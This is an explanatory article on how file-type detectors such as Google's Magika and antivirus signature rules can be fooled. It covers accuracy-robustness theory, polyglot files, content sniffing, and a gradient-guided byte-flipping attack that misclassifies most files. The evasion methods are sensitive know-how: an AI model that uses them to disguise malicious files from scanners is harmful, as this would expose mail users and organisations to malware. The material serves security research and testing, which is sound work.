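Fratantonio and colleagues required Magika to match or beat existing tools in accuracy, take less than 10 milliseconds per file once loaded, and run on a single processor without a graphics card. Their paper doesn't list resistance to manipulation as a requirement, and nothing in the training or testing would have produced or measured it.

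The training objective was cross-entropy, which for one file is −ln(score of the true type). A JavaScript file that gets a JavaScript score of 0.93 contributes a loss of 0.07, and one that gets 0.10 contributes 2.30. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the training files. Any byte pattern that tends to occur with the right type can help reduce this loss, even if a sender could easily add or remove it. Training for robustness would need a different objective, in which the loss for each file is the highest that an attacker could cause within P(x).

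Magika's developers added only random disturbances during training, not changes chosen to do the most damage. They used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. They also used CutMix, which combines pieces of different training examples, at a rate of 5%. CutMix did not significantly improve accuracy, but they kept it because it had no drawback and might help with unusual files.

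The researchers tuned the model on ordinary files and tested it on a benchmark that excluded any file antivirus engines had flagged. Testing it on another million ordinary files would make the estimate of the average error more precise, but it would not measure the worst case.

Magika reads only part of a file, which creates a different problem that better training alone can't remove. Two files that agree in the 1,536 bytes it reads get the same label, even if one is a program and the other a picture, so the label must be wrong or too general for at least one of them. This rarely matters for ordinary files, but Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker can ignore everything the classifier doesn't read. They also show that many formats leave a good deal of room for harmless changes in the part it does read.

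Magika's developers, Fratantonio and colleagues, define evasion as making a detector infer the wrong type while the intended program can still process the file correctly. They write that because anyone can download Magika's model, attackers might make small changes to a file that are calculated to mislead the network. They think it might be difficult to do this automatically without breaking the file, but they do not offer that difficulty as a defence. They conclude that "significant work is required" before the approach can resist attackers who specifically target it.

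Nasr and colleagues also quote the developers as saying they were "looking forward to seeing adversarial examples from the community". An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Google doesn't claim that Magika can resist attackers in its later announcement of Magika 1.0 or on the current project page. The word "robust" in the announcement describes only a training set that includes rare types.

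### An executable labelled as an image

In July 2024, the GitHub user lebr0nli reported in *TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples* that Magika had labelled a working Linux executable as a TGA image with a score of 1.0. The user had also built a security contest puzzle around the discovery.

Magika misclassified the altered Linux executable with complete confidence, even though its benchmark F1 score on ELF, the format of these executables, rounds to 100%. The file wasn't a borderline case like the plain text and Markdown files that lower Magika's benchmark results.

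lebr0nli suspected that the model was too sensitive to the footer, a marker at the end of TGA files. The explanation is plausible. If the footer is common in TGA files and rare elsewhere, it is an excellent cue on ordinary files, and cross-entropy training rewards the model for relying on it. Nothing in that training would teach the model that a sender can put the marker in a file of another type. Still, one file can't establish what the model had learned, and the report doesn't include an experiment that separates the footer's effect from everything else in the file.

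One of the maintainers replied that a draft of the second model correctly labelled the same file as ELF, with a score above 0.999. The maintainer acknowledged that both versions read only part of a file, which makes some bypasses possible, but defended this as a trade-off for a nearly constant running time. The maintainers said they would look into improving Magika's resilience, but that making it completely attack-proof was "likely an impossible task". They proposed adding the file to their test suite and closing the issue.

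Adding the file as a test is worthwhile because it would catch the same mistake in a later version. But the user made the file to fool the old model, which had different parameters, so passing that test doesn't show that the new model is robust. In terms of the formula, the maintainers checked one x′, but the worst-case error depends on all of P(x). There are about 8 × 10^25 ways to change exactly five of 1,536 bytes. Most would break a typical file, but even a tiny fraction of them is far too many for one correct answer to be strong evidence of robustness. A fair test would give an attacker the new model and let them make new files to fool it, with a limit on how many bytes they can change.

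### The dispute over a necessary trade-off

Researchers disagree about whether a very accurate classifier has to be vulnerable to manipulation. Most of the work concerns images, where the attacker is usually allowed to change every pixel slightly, so its percentages don't apply directly to files. The arguments still help in judging whether Magika's weakness comes from the task or from the way its developers trained it.

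Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial two-class task to prove that a conflict between accuracy and resistance to manipulation can be unavoidable. Each input has one strong cue that matches the true class 95% of the time and that the attacker's small changes can't reverse. It also has many weak cues, each a noisy number only slightly correlated with the true class.

Suppose there are 900 weak cues (an invented number), each leaning toward the right class by 0.1 with noise of standard deviation 1. One cue alone is almost useless, but averaging all 900 shrinks the noise to 1/30, or about 0.03, so the average points to the right class 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will use that average. If an attacker can shift each cue by 0.2 toward the wrong class, the average leans 0.1 that way, and the classifier is right about 0.1% of the time.

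The theorem goes further and covers every possible classifier for this task: one that is at least 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can be right on at most 19% under attack. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. After the attack, the weak cues look exactly like those of the other class. An attacked input whose strong cue is right is therefore indistinguishable from an ordinary input whose strong cue is wrong, and the classifier must treat the two alike.
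2. Ordinary inputs with a wrong strong cue make up 5% of the total. Following the strong cue on them is a mistake, and a classifier with an error of 1% can make that mistake on at most a fifth of them.
3. It therefore follows the strong cue on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs where that cue is right. These make up 95% of the total, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

A classifier that uses only the strong cue scores 95% with or without the attack, so gaining the last few points of accuracy on this task means giving up robustness. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that training on altered inputs improved accuracy on unaltered ones when there were few training images, most clearly for handwritten digits. As the amount of training data grew, the benefit disappeared and then turned into a loss.

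Ilyas and colleagues looked for such weak but useful cues in real data. They define a feature as any number computed from the input, and call it useful if on average it points toward the true class. A useful feature is robust if it still does so after the attacker makes the worst permitted change, and non-robust if it doesn't. In a script, the frequency of semicolons would probably be useful but non-robust, because an attacker can put any number of semicolons in a comment.

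In their most striking experiment, the researchers altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, and then labelled it with the wrong class. For example, an image might be labelled "cat" though a person would still see a dog. A new network trained on these images alone did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats. In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness.

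On this account, many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, which training only for accuracy encourages a classifier to learn. This would also explain why changes prepared against one model often cause errors in another, since both learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other causes exist.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as they seem, arguing that useful features should also be enough to learn good general representations of images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular set of model weights.

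If the mistake on the TGA file came from a bug in the old weights, retraining could remove it, though the new weights might have bugs of their own. If the model had learned a cue that really is predictive, a new model trained on similar files would be likely to learn it again. The second model's correct answer on one file fits the first explanation better but doesn't prove it, because more than the weights may have changed between versions.

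Yang and colleagues argue that the conflict is not inherent in real image tasks. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard collections, using the largest difference in any one pixel value. After they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images, the closest pairs were at least three times as far apart as a typical attack can move an image. In CIFAR-10, the attack changes a pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the closest training images of different classes are 0.212 apart.

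They then proved that, with such a gap, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the attacker can move an image by less than r. An altered image is then less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right. This result does not apply to the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, because noise makes its classes overlap and the attacker can shift the weak cues by the whole distance between the class averages.

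The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to train one. It assumes knowledge of where each class lies, while a training set provides only samples. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained for robustness did much better on their training images than on new ones, which they take as a sign that the methods are at fault. Adding dropout to TRADES on photographs of house numbers raised accuracy from about 92% to 94% on unaltered images and from 54% to 62% under attack. Ordinary training still did better on unaltered images, at almost 97%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new data.

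Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect errors under attack with errors under random noise. For a linear model, the distance to the nearest error is exactly −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the model makes errors on 1% of noisy versions of an image and σ is 0.1, the distance from the image to the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the typical noisy version is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Here too, an attacker can cause an error with a much smaller change than random noise makes, because the attacker can put the whole change in the direction of the nearest error instead of spreading it over thousands of directions.

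Several neural networks came close to this linear prediction, so their adversarial examples were about as near as expected from their errors in noise. Ford and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict the reported loss of accuracy from robust training, because that loss concerns images without noise. Their result gives testers a reason to try randomly altered files as well as ordinary ones, because a detector that fails on 1% of the altered files probably has worse failures nearby. But the formula requires numbers that vary smoothly, and bytes in a file format don't.

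*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) reports another difference between the two kinds of error, using an artificial visual task with an exactly known boundary between the classes. With practically unlimited training data, ordinary errors lay close to the boundary, where people also find the images hard, while adversarial errors lay almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the altered images to ones the task itself could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors. Magika's trouble with Markdown and its confident mistake on the executable fit this pattern, though one altered file is very weak evidence.

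*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the conflict between accuracy and resistance to manipulation to shortcut correlations, which hold in the training data but break when conditions change. It recommends using features that are causally tied to the right answer. These are often hard to identify in images but easier to identify in file formats, because a specification usually states which bytes a program needs to read the file. A detector built this way would give less weight to a footer or spacing pattern that programs don't need.

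Whether a detector can be both accurate and robust may therefore depend on the file types involved. JavaScript and TypeScript overlap, since the same few lines can be valid in both. A detector may then have only weak cues such as style to go on, much as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, and an attacker can change them. A PDF and a PNG each need structure that the other lacks, so they are closer to the separated classes of Yang and colleagues, provided that the detector reads the part of the file where they differ. Nasr and colleagues found that training Magika on altered files lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones, but that result comes from one training method and one architecture, and doesn't show that every accurate detector must be fragile.

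## How signature rules are deceived, and how a classifier compares

A signature rule checks whether a file contains certain bytes. The program that later opens the file tries to read it, and often tolerates damaged or unusual files. A file can therefore match the signature for one type and still open as another. A trained classifier doesn't remove this problem, because its test also differs from the opening program's.

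### When one file passes two tests

Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, set out three conditions under which a file of type A can pass for type B:

1. The two signatures don't conflict, meaning that they never require different bytes at the same position.
2. The detector matches the signature for B before the one for A.
3. The program that opens files of type A still accepts the file when it contains both signatures.

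PNG images and Windows executables can't satisfy the first condition, since each needs its own magic bytes at the start. TAR, an old Unix archive format, can be paired with many other types because a valid TAR file may have almost anything in its first 254 bytes, where most formats keep their magic bytes. The second condition depends on the order of the rules, because both `file` and the open-source virus scanner ClamAV stop at the first match. Jana and Shmatikov found 12 pairs of types in ClamAV that met all three conditions.

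The third condition is the hardest for a detector's developers to handle. Many format specifications leave details undefined, and programs accept files that break even the clear parts. To predict which files will open, a detector would have to copy the behavior and bugs of every version of every program its users might have. Jana and Shmatikov note that after years of testing, OpenOffice and Microsoft Office still read files differently in hundreds of ways.

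### Spaces around an equals sign

Spaces around an equals sign can keep `file` from recognising JavaScript, as a comparison of three snippets in Google's Magika paper shows. `file` labelled the first, a tutorial exercise that asks for the user's name, "ASCII text". It gave the same label to the second, which began with `_BUNDLE_START_TIME_ = "1";`. The third was `_BUNDLE_START_TIME_="1";`, without the spaces, and `file` recognised it as JavaScript. Magika labelled all three correctly.

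The spaces don't change how the JavaScript runs, so `file` probably has a rule that looks for this exact phrase. The second snippet, as printed, also contains a short function that the third lacks, so the example doesn't strictly isolate the effect of the spaces, although the caption attributes the change of label to them.

When the spacing is only a programmer's habit, the wrong label is a failure of benign accuracy, though the paper calls it one of robustness. An attacker can also make the same edit deliberately to evade detection, and needs only one spacing style that works, however rare it is. Fratantonio and colleagues write that adding white space might be enough to evade a signature rule. Magika's three correct labels suggest that it handles this spacing well, but they don't show whether some other harmless edit would cause an error.

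### Browsers that guess

Web browsers gave attackers an early way to exploit the gap. A browser may guess a file's type from its contents, which is called content sniffing, instead of relying on the MIME type that the server declares. According to *internet explorer facilitates cross site scripting* (2007), Internet Explorer made its guess first and treated almost any file as HTML if it had HTML tags in its first few hundred bytes. The post linked to a one-pixel PNG image with a script in its comment field. Firefox displayed the image, but Internet Explorer treated it as a web page and ran the script.

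A website would be right to accept this upload as an image, because the file was a valid PNG. But the script would run with the website's authority, so it could read a visitor's data or act in the visitor's name, an attack called cross-site scripting. *Mime sniffing* (2009) suggests that Gmail avoided displaying attached images directly for this reason, and describes the `nosniff` header, which a website can send to tell the browser not to guess the file's type.

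Adam Barth and colleagues modelled the algorithms four major browsers used to guess file types and compared them with websites' upload filters to find files that the browsers and filters would treat differently. According to Jana and Shmatikov, the team's defence was a set of signatures that never classify a file as HTML if its first bytes match another format, whatever follows. *Media Type Sniffing* (Barth and Hickson, 2010), a draft internet standard, advised browsers to avoid guessing if possible and otherwise to use its algorithm, so that servers could predict the result.

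Jana and Shmatikov argue that Barth's defence doesn't carry over to virus scanners, which handle many more formats, including some, like TAR, that they can't recognise by the first bytes alone. Formats with no signature are even harder to handle. In a 2014 discussion of web standards, Zalewski noted that a legitimate plain text or CSV file, such as a tutorial on HTML, may match an HTML signature. Someone who controls the text can also forge a signature. Hickson (2014) agreed, and replied that a browser would have to check the declared type first. Classifiers are limited too. If the same bytes are harmless when shown as text and dangerous when run as a web page, a detector can't determine from the bytes which will happen, however much it is trained.

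The problem extends beyond one browser. *Don't Sniff the MIME* describes an Apache web server module that guesses the type of files with unfamiliar extensions. A website could accept an upload as another type of file, and the server could then send it to visitors labelled as HTML. *Tug-of-War* (2017) describes a file on a Mac that had a PDF icon and no extension. When the user clicked on it, it ran as JavaScript in the browser instead of opening in the PDF viewer.

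### Thirty-six virus scanners

Jana and Shmatikov tested whether such disagreements could hide malware from antivirus products. They used VirusTotal to run 36 scanners on files infected with five simple, well-known test viruses. They altered only the parts of each file that describe its type or structure, and left the virus unchanged. They counted an attack as successful if the scanner detected the virus in the original file but missed it in the altered one, and at least one program could still open or run the altered file.

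They found 45 attacks, and every scanner was vulnerable to some of them. In 21 of the attacks, the file was disguised as another type:

| Real type of the infected file | Disguises reported | Scanners fooled by each disguise, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| TAR archive | 10 | 2 to 16 |
| Linux executable | 3 | 9 or 10 |
| Windows executable | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Word document | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| RAR archive | 1 | 33 |

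The disguises other than the RAR archive fooled an average of 6 scanners each, or one in six. An attacker who didn't know which scanner the recipient used would usually have failed with one of these disguises, but would have had a much better chance with several. Jana and Shmatikov report that no scanner detected the virus in the disguised RAR archive. Their table lists only 33 scanners as vulnerable, perhaps because the other three had also missed the virus in the undisguised archive. The disguised archive needed repair before it would open, but the RAR program could repair it, and the researchers expected most users to agree if asked.

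A scanner could sometimes still find a virus in a mislabeled file by searching the file's raw bytes. A wrong label did the most harm when the scanner used it to decide whether to scan the file at all. ClamAV, for example, skipped certain video and audio formats because no major virus affected them, so it did not scan an infected archive that it had misidentified as a video.

The other 24 attacks exploited differences in how scanners and programs read a file's structure, so they could succeed even when the scanner identified the file type correctly. One altered TAR archive got past 35 of the 36 scanners. A more accurate file-type detector would not have helped, because the scanners recognised the file as a TAR archive but looked for its contents in the wrong place.

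These scanners date from around 2011, and VirusTotal ran them from the command line, so they couldn't detect threats by watching programs run, as a product on the user's own computer can. The study therefore doesn't measure how often current products fail, but it does show that signature rules were easy to deceive even in products built to resist attackers.

### Files with more than one type

A polyglot is valid as two or more file types, so it has no single correct label, and what it does depends on which program opens it. TAR programs ignore extra data at the end of a file and ZIP programs ignore it at the beginning, so Jana and Shmatikov could make one file that was both a TAR archive and a virus-infected ZIP archive. Twenty of the 36 scanners missed the virus.

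Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, describe four ways of combining two files, using names introduced by the researcher Ange Albertini:

- In a stack, one file follows the other.
- In a parasite, one file sits in a comment of the other.
- In a zipper, each file sits in the other's comments.
- In a cavity, one file fills unused space in the other.

Polyglots can deceive people as well as scanners. In a case Koch and colleagues recount, a victim opens a PDF authorising a bank transfer and signs it digitally. The file is also a TIFF image that shows a larger amount. The sender changes only the extension, so that the bank's computer opens the file as an image. The signature remains valid because the file's contents haven't changed.

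Even a perfect detector can't fully describe a file that is both a JPEG image and a Java program (JAR) if it returns only one label. "JPEG" is correct, but a mail service that relies on that label won't send the file to the scanner for Java programs. Checking Magika's scores for other types doesn't fully solve the problem, because the scores add up to 1 and two types can't both score above 0.5, however clear the evidence for each. Fratantonio and colleagues suggest looking at the several highest-scoring types, but they did not test how well this works. A multi-label classifier can report both JPEG and JAR because it decides on each type separately.

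Between November 2022 and January 2023, Koch and colleagues searched public reports on malware and found 15 attacks that had used polyglots, along with 30 polyglot files. One of the files came from the campaign behind IcedID, a program that steals banking details, and combined a Windows help file with a script. The help file showed a harmless window while the script started the malware. The search covered only attacks that someone had noticed and reported, so it doesn't show how common polyglots are.

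The researchers also cite an earlier test in which four commercial security products detected none of 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java programs. They think the products identified the files as images and never examined the Java part, but say they can't prove this.

### Training a detector to find polyglots

To build a better detector, Koch and colleagues wrote a program that combines harmless files in ways they had seen in real attacks. They used its output to train PolyConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. One version says whether a file is a polyglot, and another lists all its types. They compared PolyConv with existing tools, most of which rely on signature rules:

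| Task | Best existing tool | Its F1 score | PolyConv's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a file is a polyglot | polyfile | 93.32% | 99.20% |
| List all the types in a file | polydet | 83.74% | 99.47% |

The existing tools produced few false alarms on the first task but missed many polyglots. `file` was very good at identifying the first type in a file but poor at finding the second. It also scored lower on the second task because it labelled JavaScript and PowerShell simply as text. Polyfile and polydet do the same because they depend on its detection library.

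The F1 scores on the first task need careful interpretation because the test set contained 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. A program that called every file a polyglot would have had a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.955 (213,109 / 223,084), and an F1 score of 97.7%, well above the best existing tool's score.

If PolyConv's 99.20% score covers the whole test set, it made about 3,400 mistakes. The score doesn't show whether these were missed polyglots or false alarms. If they were all false alarms, PolyConv wrongly flagged a third of the ordinary files. It also scored 0.99998 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all cut-offs, so some cut-off probably gives far fewer false alarms. Even so, the false-alarm rate matters much more in a mail service, where nearly all attachments are ordinary, than it did in this test.

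The researchers kept the source files for training and testing separate, but the same program made the polyglots in both sets. They don't promise good results on formats absent from the training data, such as modern Office documents. PolyConv can also read only a limited amount of each file, so it would miss a second file that begins past that limit.

Koch and colleagues also tried handwritten rules for finding foreign content in image files. The rules had a recall of 82.08% and an F1 score of 90.15%, which implies a precision of almost 100%. They hardly ever raised a false alarm but missed nearly one polyglot in five, especially those containing scripts. Each new combination of formats could require another rule, and flexible script formats had no fixed pattern for a rule to match. A tool that copies only the picture into a new file worked better for images. It removed the hidden content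 from all 392 polyglots the researchers checked, without having to identify that content.

### What an attacker needs to know

An attacker can read the rules of an open-source detector and look for types whose signatures don't conflict. Keeping the rules secret offers little protection. Jana and Shmatikov wrote a program that changed one header field at a time, then checked whether the file's usual application still accepted it and whether a scanner still found the virus. Without access to any scanner's code, the program found dozens of errors in 21 products. Three of their attacks also got past Gmail's scanner, although they didn't know which product Gmail used.

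Choosing byte changes from Magika's published parameters takes more specialist knowledge than reading a signature rule, but software can do the calculation. Nasr and colleagues found that Gmail was using the published parameters when they studied it, so an attacker could prepare a file on their own computer and expect the same result in Gmail. When the parameters are secret, an attacker can still send test files and observe the results, or prepare a file that deceives a similar model and may also deceive the target.

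### Finding and repairing errors

A maintainer can trace a label to a single rule, and can also search the whole list for pairs of signatures that might fit in one file, as Jana and Shmatikov did with ClamAV. Nobody can audit a neural network this way. A maintainer can measure which bytes affected the network's scores for a particular file, but this doesn't show what the network will do with the next one.

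The effect of repairing a rule is also easier to predict. When `file` widened its search for PDF headers, every PDF with its header in the added range benefited, not only the appeals court's. But the wider search also gave a sender more places to put a misleading `%PDF-`. A maintainer also has to check that a new rule doesn't conflict with older ones and put it in the right place in the list.

Signature rules can stay vulnerable to a known disguise even when the repair is easy. Jana and Shmatikov's most successful disguise made a RAR archive pass for a Windows executable, which people already knew was possible before the two tested it.

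Retraining Magika to correct an error takes several days, though its developers can automate the work. The new model may also handle similar files that nobody has reported, which a single rule seldom does for script formats. But the model may learn only the alteration in the new examples, or start making mistakes on other files.

### Are rules safer, or is a classifier harder to fool?

Signature rules are easier to inspect than a classifier, but the antivirus study is strong evidence that this doesn't make them safer. Attackers can inspect the rules too, and could deceive even those they couldn't see. A mail service that went back to rules alone because Magika can be fooled would still have a known weakness, and would recognise fewer scripts in ordinary mail.

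The opposite claim, that learning from a file's contents makes a detector harder to fool, is partly plausible. According to Nasr and colleagues, some programs skip an unfamiliar header and open the file anyway, while a simple detector that reads only the first few bytes is misled. A classifier that also reads the middle and end has other evidence. But it can give weight to bytes that the program opening the file ignores, which may be why Magika mistook a Linux executable for a TGA image. PolyConv's results don't settle the matter, because the testers didn't alter polyglots specifically to fool it.

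None of these studies attacked signature rules and a trained classifier with the same files and under the same limits, so they don't show which is harder to deceive. Jana and Shmatikov measured the percentage of scanners that a given disguise fooled, while Nasr and colleagues measured the percentage of files that fooled Magika after a given number of byte changes, so the two percentages can't be compared.

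In a direct comparison, an attacker would adapt to each detector in turn, and an attack would succeed only if the altered file still worked as its original type. The limit on changes to the file would need to be chosen carefully, because it could decide the result. If it covered only changes to existing bytes, the attacker could append a whole second file without using up any of the limit. Counting added bytes as well would rule out most polyglots but still allow small changes chosen to mislead a neural network.

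## Testing a classifier with deliberately altered files

In a robustness test, the tester plays the attacker, taking files that a detector labels correctly and searching for altered versions that it gets wrong. The work has five steps:

1. State what the attacker wants, what they know about the detector, and which changes they may make.
2. Choose the files to attack.
3. For each file, search for the permitted change that does the most damage.
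4. Check that the altered file still works as its original type.
5. Report the attack success rate for each byte budget.

Nasr and colleagues tested Magika this way and reported that changing a few bytes caused it to misclassify 90% of files. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how they handled each step.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Suppose a vendor claims that its detector withstands changes to ten bytes. Someone who fools the detector by appending a whole second file hasn't refuted that claim, but has shown that the detector gives a mail service less protection than it seemed to.

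An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. Attacks on routing fall in between, because only some wrong labels send a file to a different scanner. If a mail service sends Word and Excel files to the same Office scanner, an attacker gains nothing by making a Word document pass for a spreadsheet. A generic label such as "Unknown binary data" may help the attacker as much as a wrong one. A mail service should therefore count how often an attack changes the scanner as well as how often it changes the label. Nasr and colleagues mostly counted wrong labels, which is a fair test of Magika but may overstate how often a file would escape the right scanner.

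The current vocabulary for the attacker's knowledge comes from NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy by the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology. Altering a file to get a wrong label is an evasion attack in this taxonomy, as opposed to a poisoning attack, which tampers with a model's training. The taxonomy has three levels of knowledge:

| Term | What the attacker knows | Example for a file-type classifier |
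|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including the training data and the model's architecture | A member of the team that built it |
| Gray-box | Part of it, such as the architecture but not the parameters | Someone who trains a similar model from a published description |
| Black-box | Little or nothing, though they may be able to submit inputs and see the answers | Someone who can only send files and watch what happens |

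An attacker who downloads Magika has its parameters but not Google's training files. Under the general definition in the table, that is gray-box knowledge. But NIST's chapter on evasion describes a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture and parameters, which would include this attacker. Nasr and colleagues use "white-box" in this narrower sense, as does everything below. They call an attacker "black-box" if they know the architecture and training code and can collect similar files, which NIST would call gray-box. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticizes this overloading of terms. A list of what the attacker has is more useful to a reader than any of the three terms.

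Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the whole defence works, except for a small secret, such as a key, that the defender can easily replace. A detector that resists an attacker with the exact model also resists one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't hold. The assumption was also realistic for Magika, because Gmail was using the published parameters.

Black-box attackers have to rely on the detector's output. Some attacks use the scores, and others need only the final label. NIST reports that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, but it gives no figure for file-type detection. A mail service would reveal less to an attacker than a tool that prints its scores.

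Real attackers may not use sophisticated search methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. A test of a file-type detector should also include crude disguises, such as the header changes that worked on antivirus scanners, because a detector could withstand a sophisticated search and still misclassify a crudely disguised file.

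### Choosing the files

Nasr and colleagues randomly chose ten files from each of the 113 file types in Magika's test set, 1,130 in all. The result, like the benchmark scores, therefore doesn't reflect any real service's traffic.

If a classifier misidentifies 1,017 of 1,130 altered files, or 90%, the random choice of files could shift that percentage by about 2 points either way. The results for a single type are much less certain. In a random sample of ten files of one type, an attack that could fool 75% of all files of that type would still fool all ten about once in 18 tries. A service concerned mainly with JavaScript would need to test a few hundred scripts.

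The researchers describe the misclassified files as malicious, but Magika's developers had excluded any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine had flagged, so most of the 1,130 files were probably harmless. This may not matter much, because Magika identifies a file's type, not whether it is harmful. Still, malware can have an unusual structure, which could make its label easier or harder to change. Tests of a detector for a mail scanner should include known malicious files of the types that the service routes.

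Carlini and colleagues also note that publications differ on whether to attack only files that the model labelled correctly at first. The choice hardly matters for a detector that is right 99% of the time. But if a detector mislabels 30% of files before the attack, and the attack overturns half of its correct answers, the success rate is 50% when only the correctly labelled files are counted and 65% when all files are counted, including those already mislabelled.

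### How gradients point to influential bytes

The tester needs to find a harmful change to each file. Trying every possible change is practical only when altering a single byte. Magika reads 1,536 bytes, so there are 1,536 × 255 = 391,680 ways to change one of them. At the speed Magika's developers measured, one processor core could check them all in about 38 minutes. Changing two bytes gives about 77 billion versions, which would take the same core 14 years.

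An attacker who has the model's parameters can use its gradient instead. The attacker wants to raise Magika's loss, which training lowered. The gradient lists, for each input number, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased very slightly. A computer can calculate the whole list at once with little more work than running the model. In the earlier example of a detector that reads 1,536 bytes but depends on only 20 of them, the gradient would be zero for the other 1,516, so the attacker would find the 20 with one calculation.

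With images, the attacker can follow the gradient directly, since a pixel can become slightly brighter. A byte can't become slightly more like a semicolon. It either is one or isn't. Magika's gradient applies to each byte's embedding, its list of 128 numbers, but only 256 such lists correspond to bytes, and the attacker has to jump from one to another. The gradient gives an estimate of what a jump would do:

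Estimated rise in loss = g · (e_new − e_old)

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current byte and its replacement, g is the part of the gradient for this position, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The table shows a made-up example in which each embedding has two numbers instead of 128 and g is (0.5, −1.0).

| Byte | Embedding | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
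|---|---|---|---|
| Current byte | (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement A | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Replacement B | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

For A, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 + (−1.0) × (−1.2) = 1.4. This is far too high because the gradient describes how the loss changes right next to the current embedding, and A is some distance away. An attacker who trusted the estimate would pick A, although B raises the loss three times as much.

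The attacker uses the gradient to shortlist promising changes, runs the model on each one, keeps the change that raises the loss most, and calculates a new gradient for the altered file. This search repeats until the label changes or the budget runs out. Nasr and colleagues adapted it from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method other researchers had developed to find strings of text that mislead language models. Their version for Magika changes bytes already in the file instead of adding text at the end, as the original does.

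A search like this takes the best single step each time, so it may miss two changes that work only in combination. Its success also depends on how many candidates the tester tries. When Nasr and colleagues tried more candidates per step, the attack improved up to about 8,000 candidates, with little gain beyond that. A tester who stopped at a few dozen would have measured a lower success rate on the same model and might have called it more robust.

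### Altered files that still work

A search that considers only the model may produce a "PDF" that no PDF reader will open. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish between attacks on the numbers a model receives, which they call the feature space, and attacks that must yield a real, working object, which belong to the problem space. They list four things that someone designing an attack of the second kind has to specify. Applied to files, they are:

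- **Available changes:** what the attacker can do to a file automatically. They might be able to add a comment to a script, for example, but not remove any code.
- **Preserved behaviour:** what the altered file must still do. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues count them as equivalent if both pass the same set of tests. A tester might run both versions of a script on the same inputs and compare the outputs.
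- **Plausibility:** whether the file would look normal to a person who inspected it. An analyst might notice a comment full of random characters, though most recipients of an attachment never look at its bytes.
- **Resistance to preprocessing:** whether the change would survive any cleaning that the file goes through first. If a mail service strips comments from scripts before identifying their type, an attack hidden in a comment fails.

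An attacker who alters a file may have to make further changes to keep it working. Some formats contain a checksum, a number calculated from other bytes so that a program can detect damage. If the attacker changes one of those bytes, the checksum must be updated, and if the classifier reads the checksum, its new value may change the scores in either direction. Pierazzi and colleagues call these by-products side-effect features. They can be hard to predict in software, because a borrowed piece of code brings its own dependencies. They are easier for an attacker to predict in file-type detection, because Magika's input is mostly a direct copy of bytes from the file.

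Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a working file can fool the model only if some permitted change to the model's input would fool it. A tester can therefore start with the simpler attack, which changes the input without checking whether the file still works. If an exhaustive search finds no one-byte change that fools the model, no working file that differs from the original in one byte can fool it either. Finding such a change doesn't prove that a working file can fool the model, because the change may break every file that contains it.

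An altered file must still work, but that requirement alone offers little protection. Pierazzi and colleagues inserted pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones until a malware classifier accepted them. Using a collection of 170,000 apps, their program took only a few minutes on average to produce each disguised app. The disguised apps also got past a hardened version of the classifier, designed to spread its reliance over more features so that an attacker would have to change more of them.

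### What the attack did to Magika

Nasr and colleagues first ignored all format requirements, so the attack could overwrite any byte that Magika reads, including magic bytes. They then repeated it on seven common formats (PDF, ZIP, DOCX, XLSX, PNG, JavaScript and Linux executables), changing only bytes that the program opening the file doesn't need. The main results were:

| Permitted changes | Bytes changed | Files misclassified |
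|---|---|---|
| Any byte, 113 types | Fewer than 3 | Over half of binary files |
| Any byte, 113 types | 5 | 90% |
| Any byte, 113 types | 10 | Nearly all |
| Format-preserving, 7 formats | 13 | 90% |
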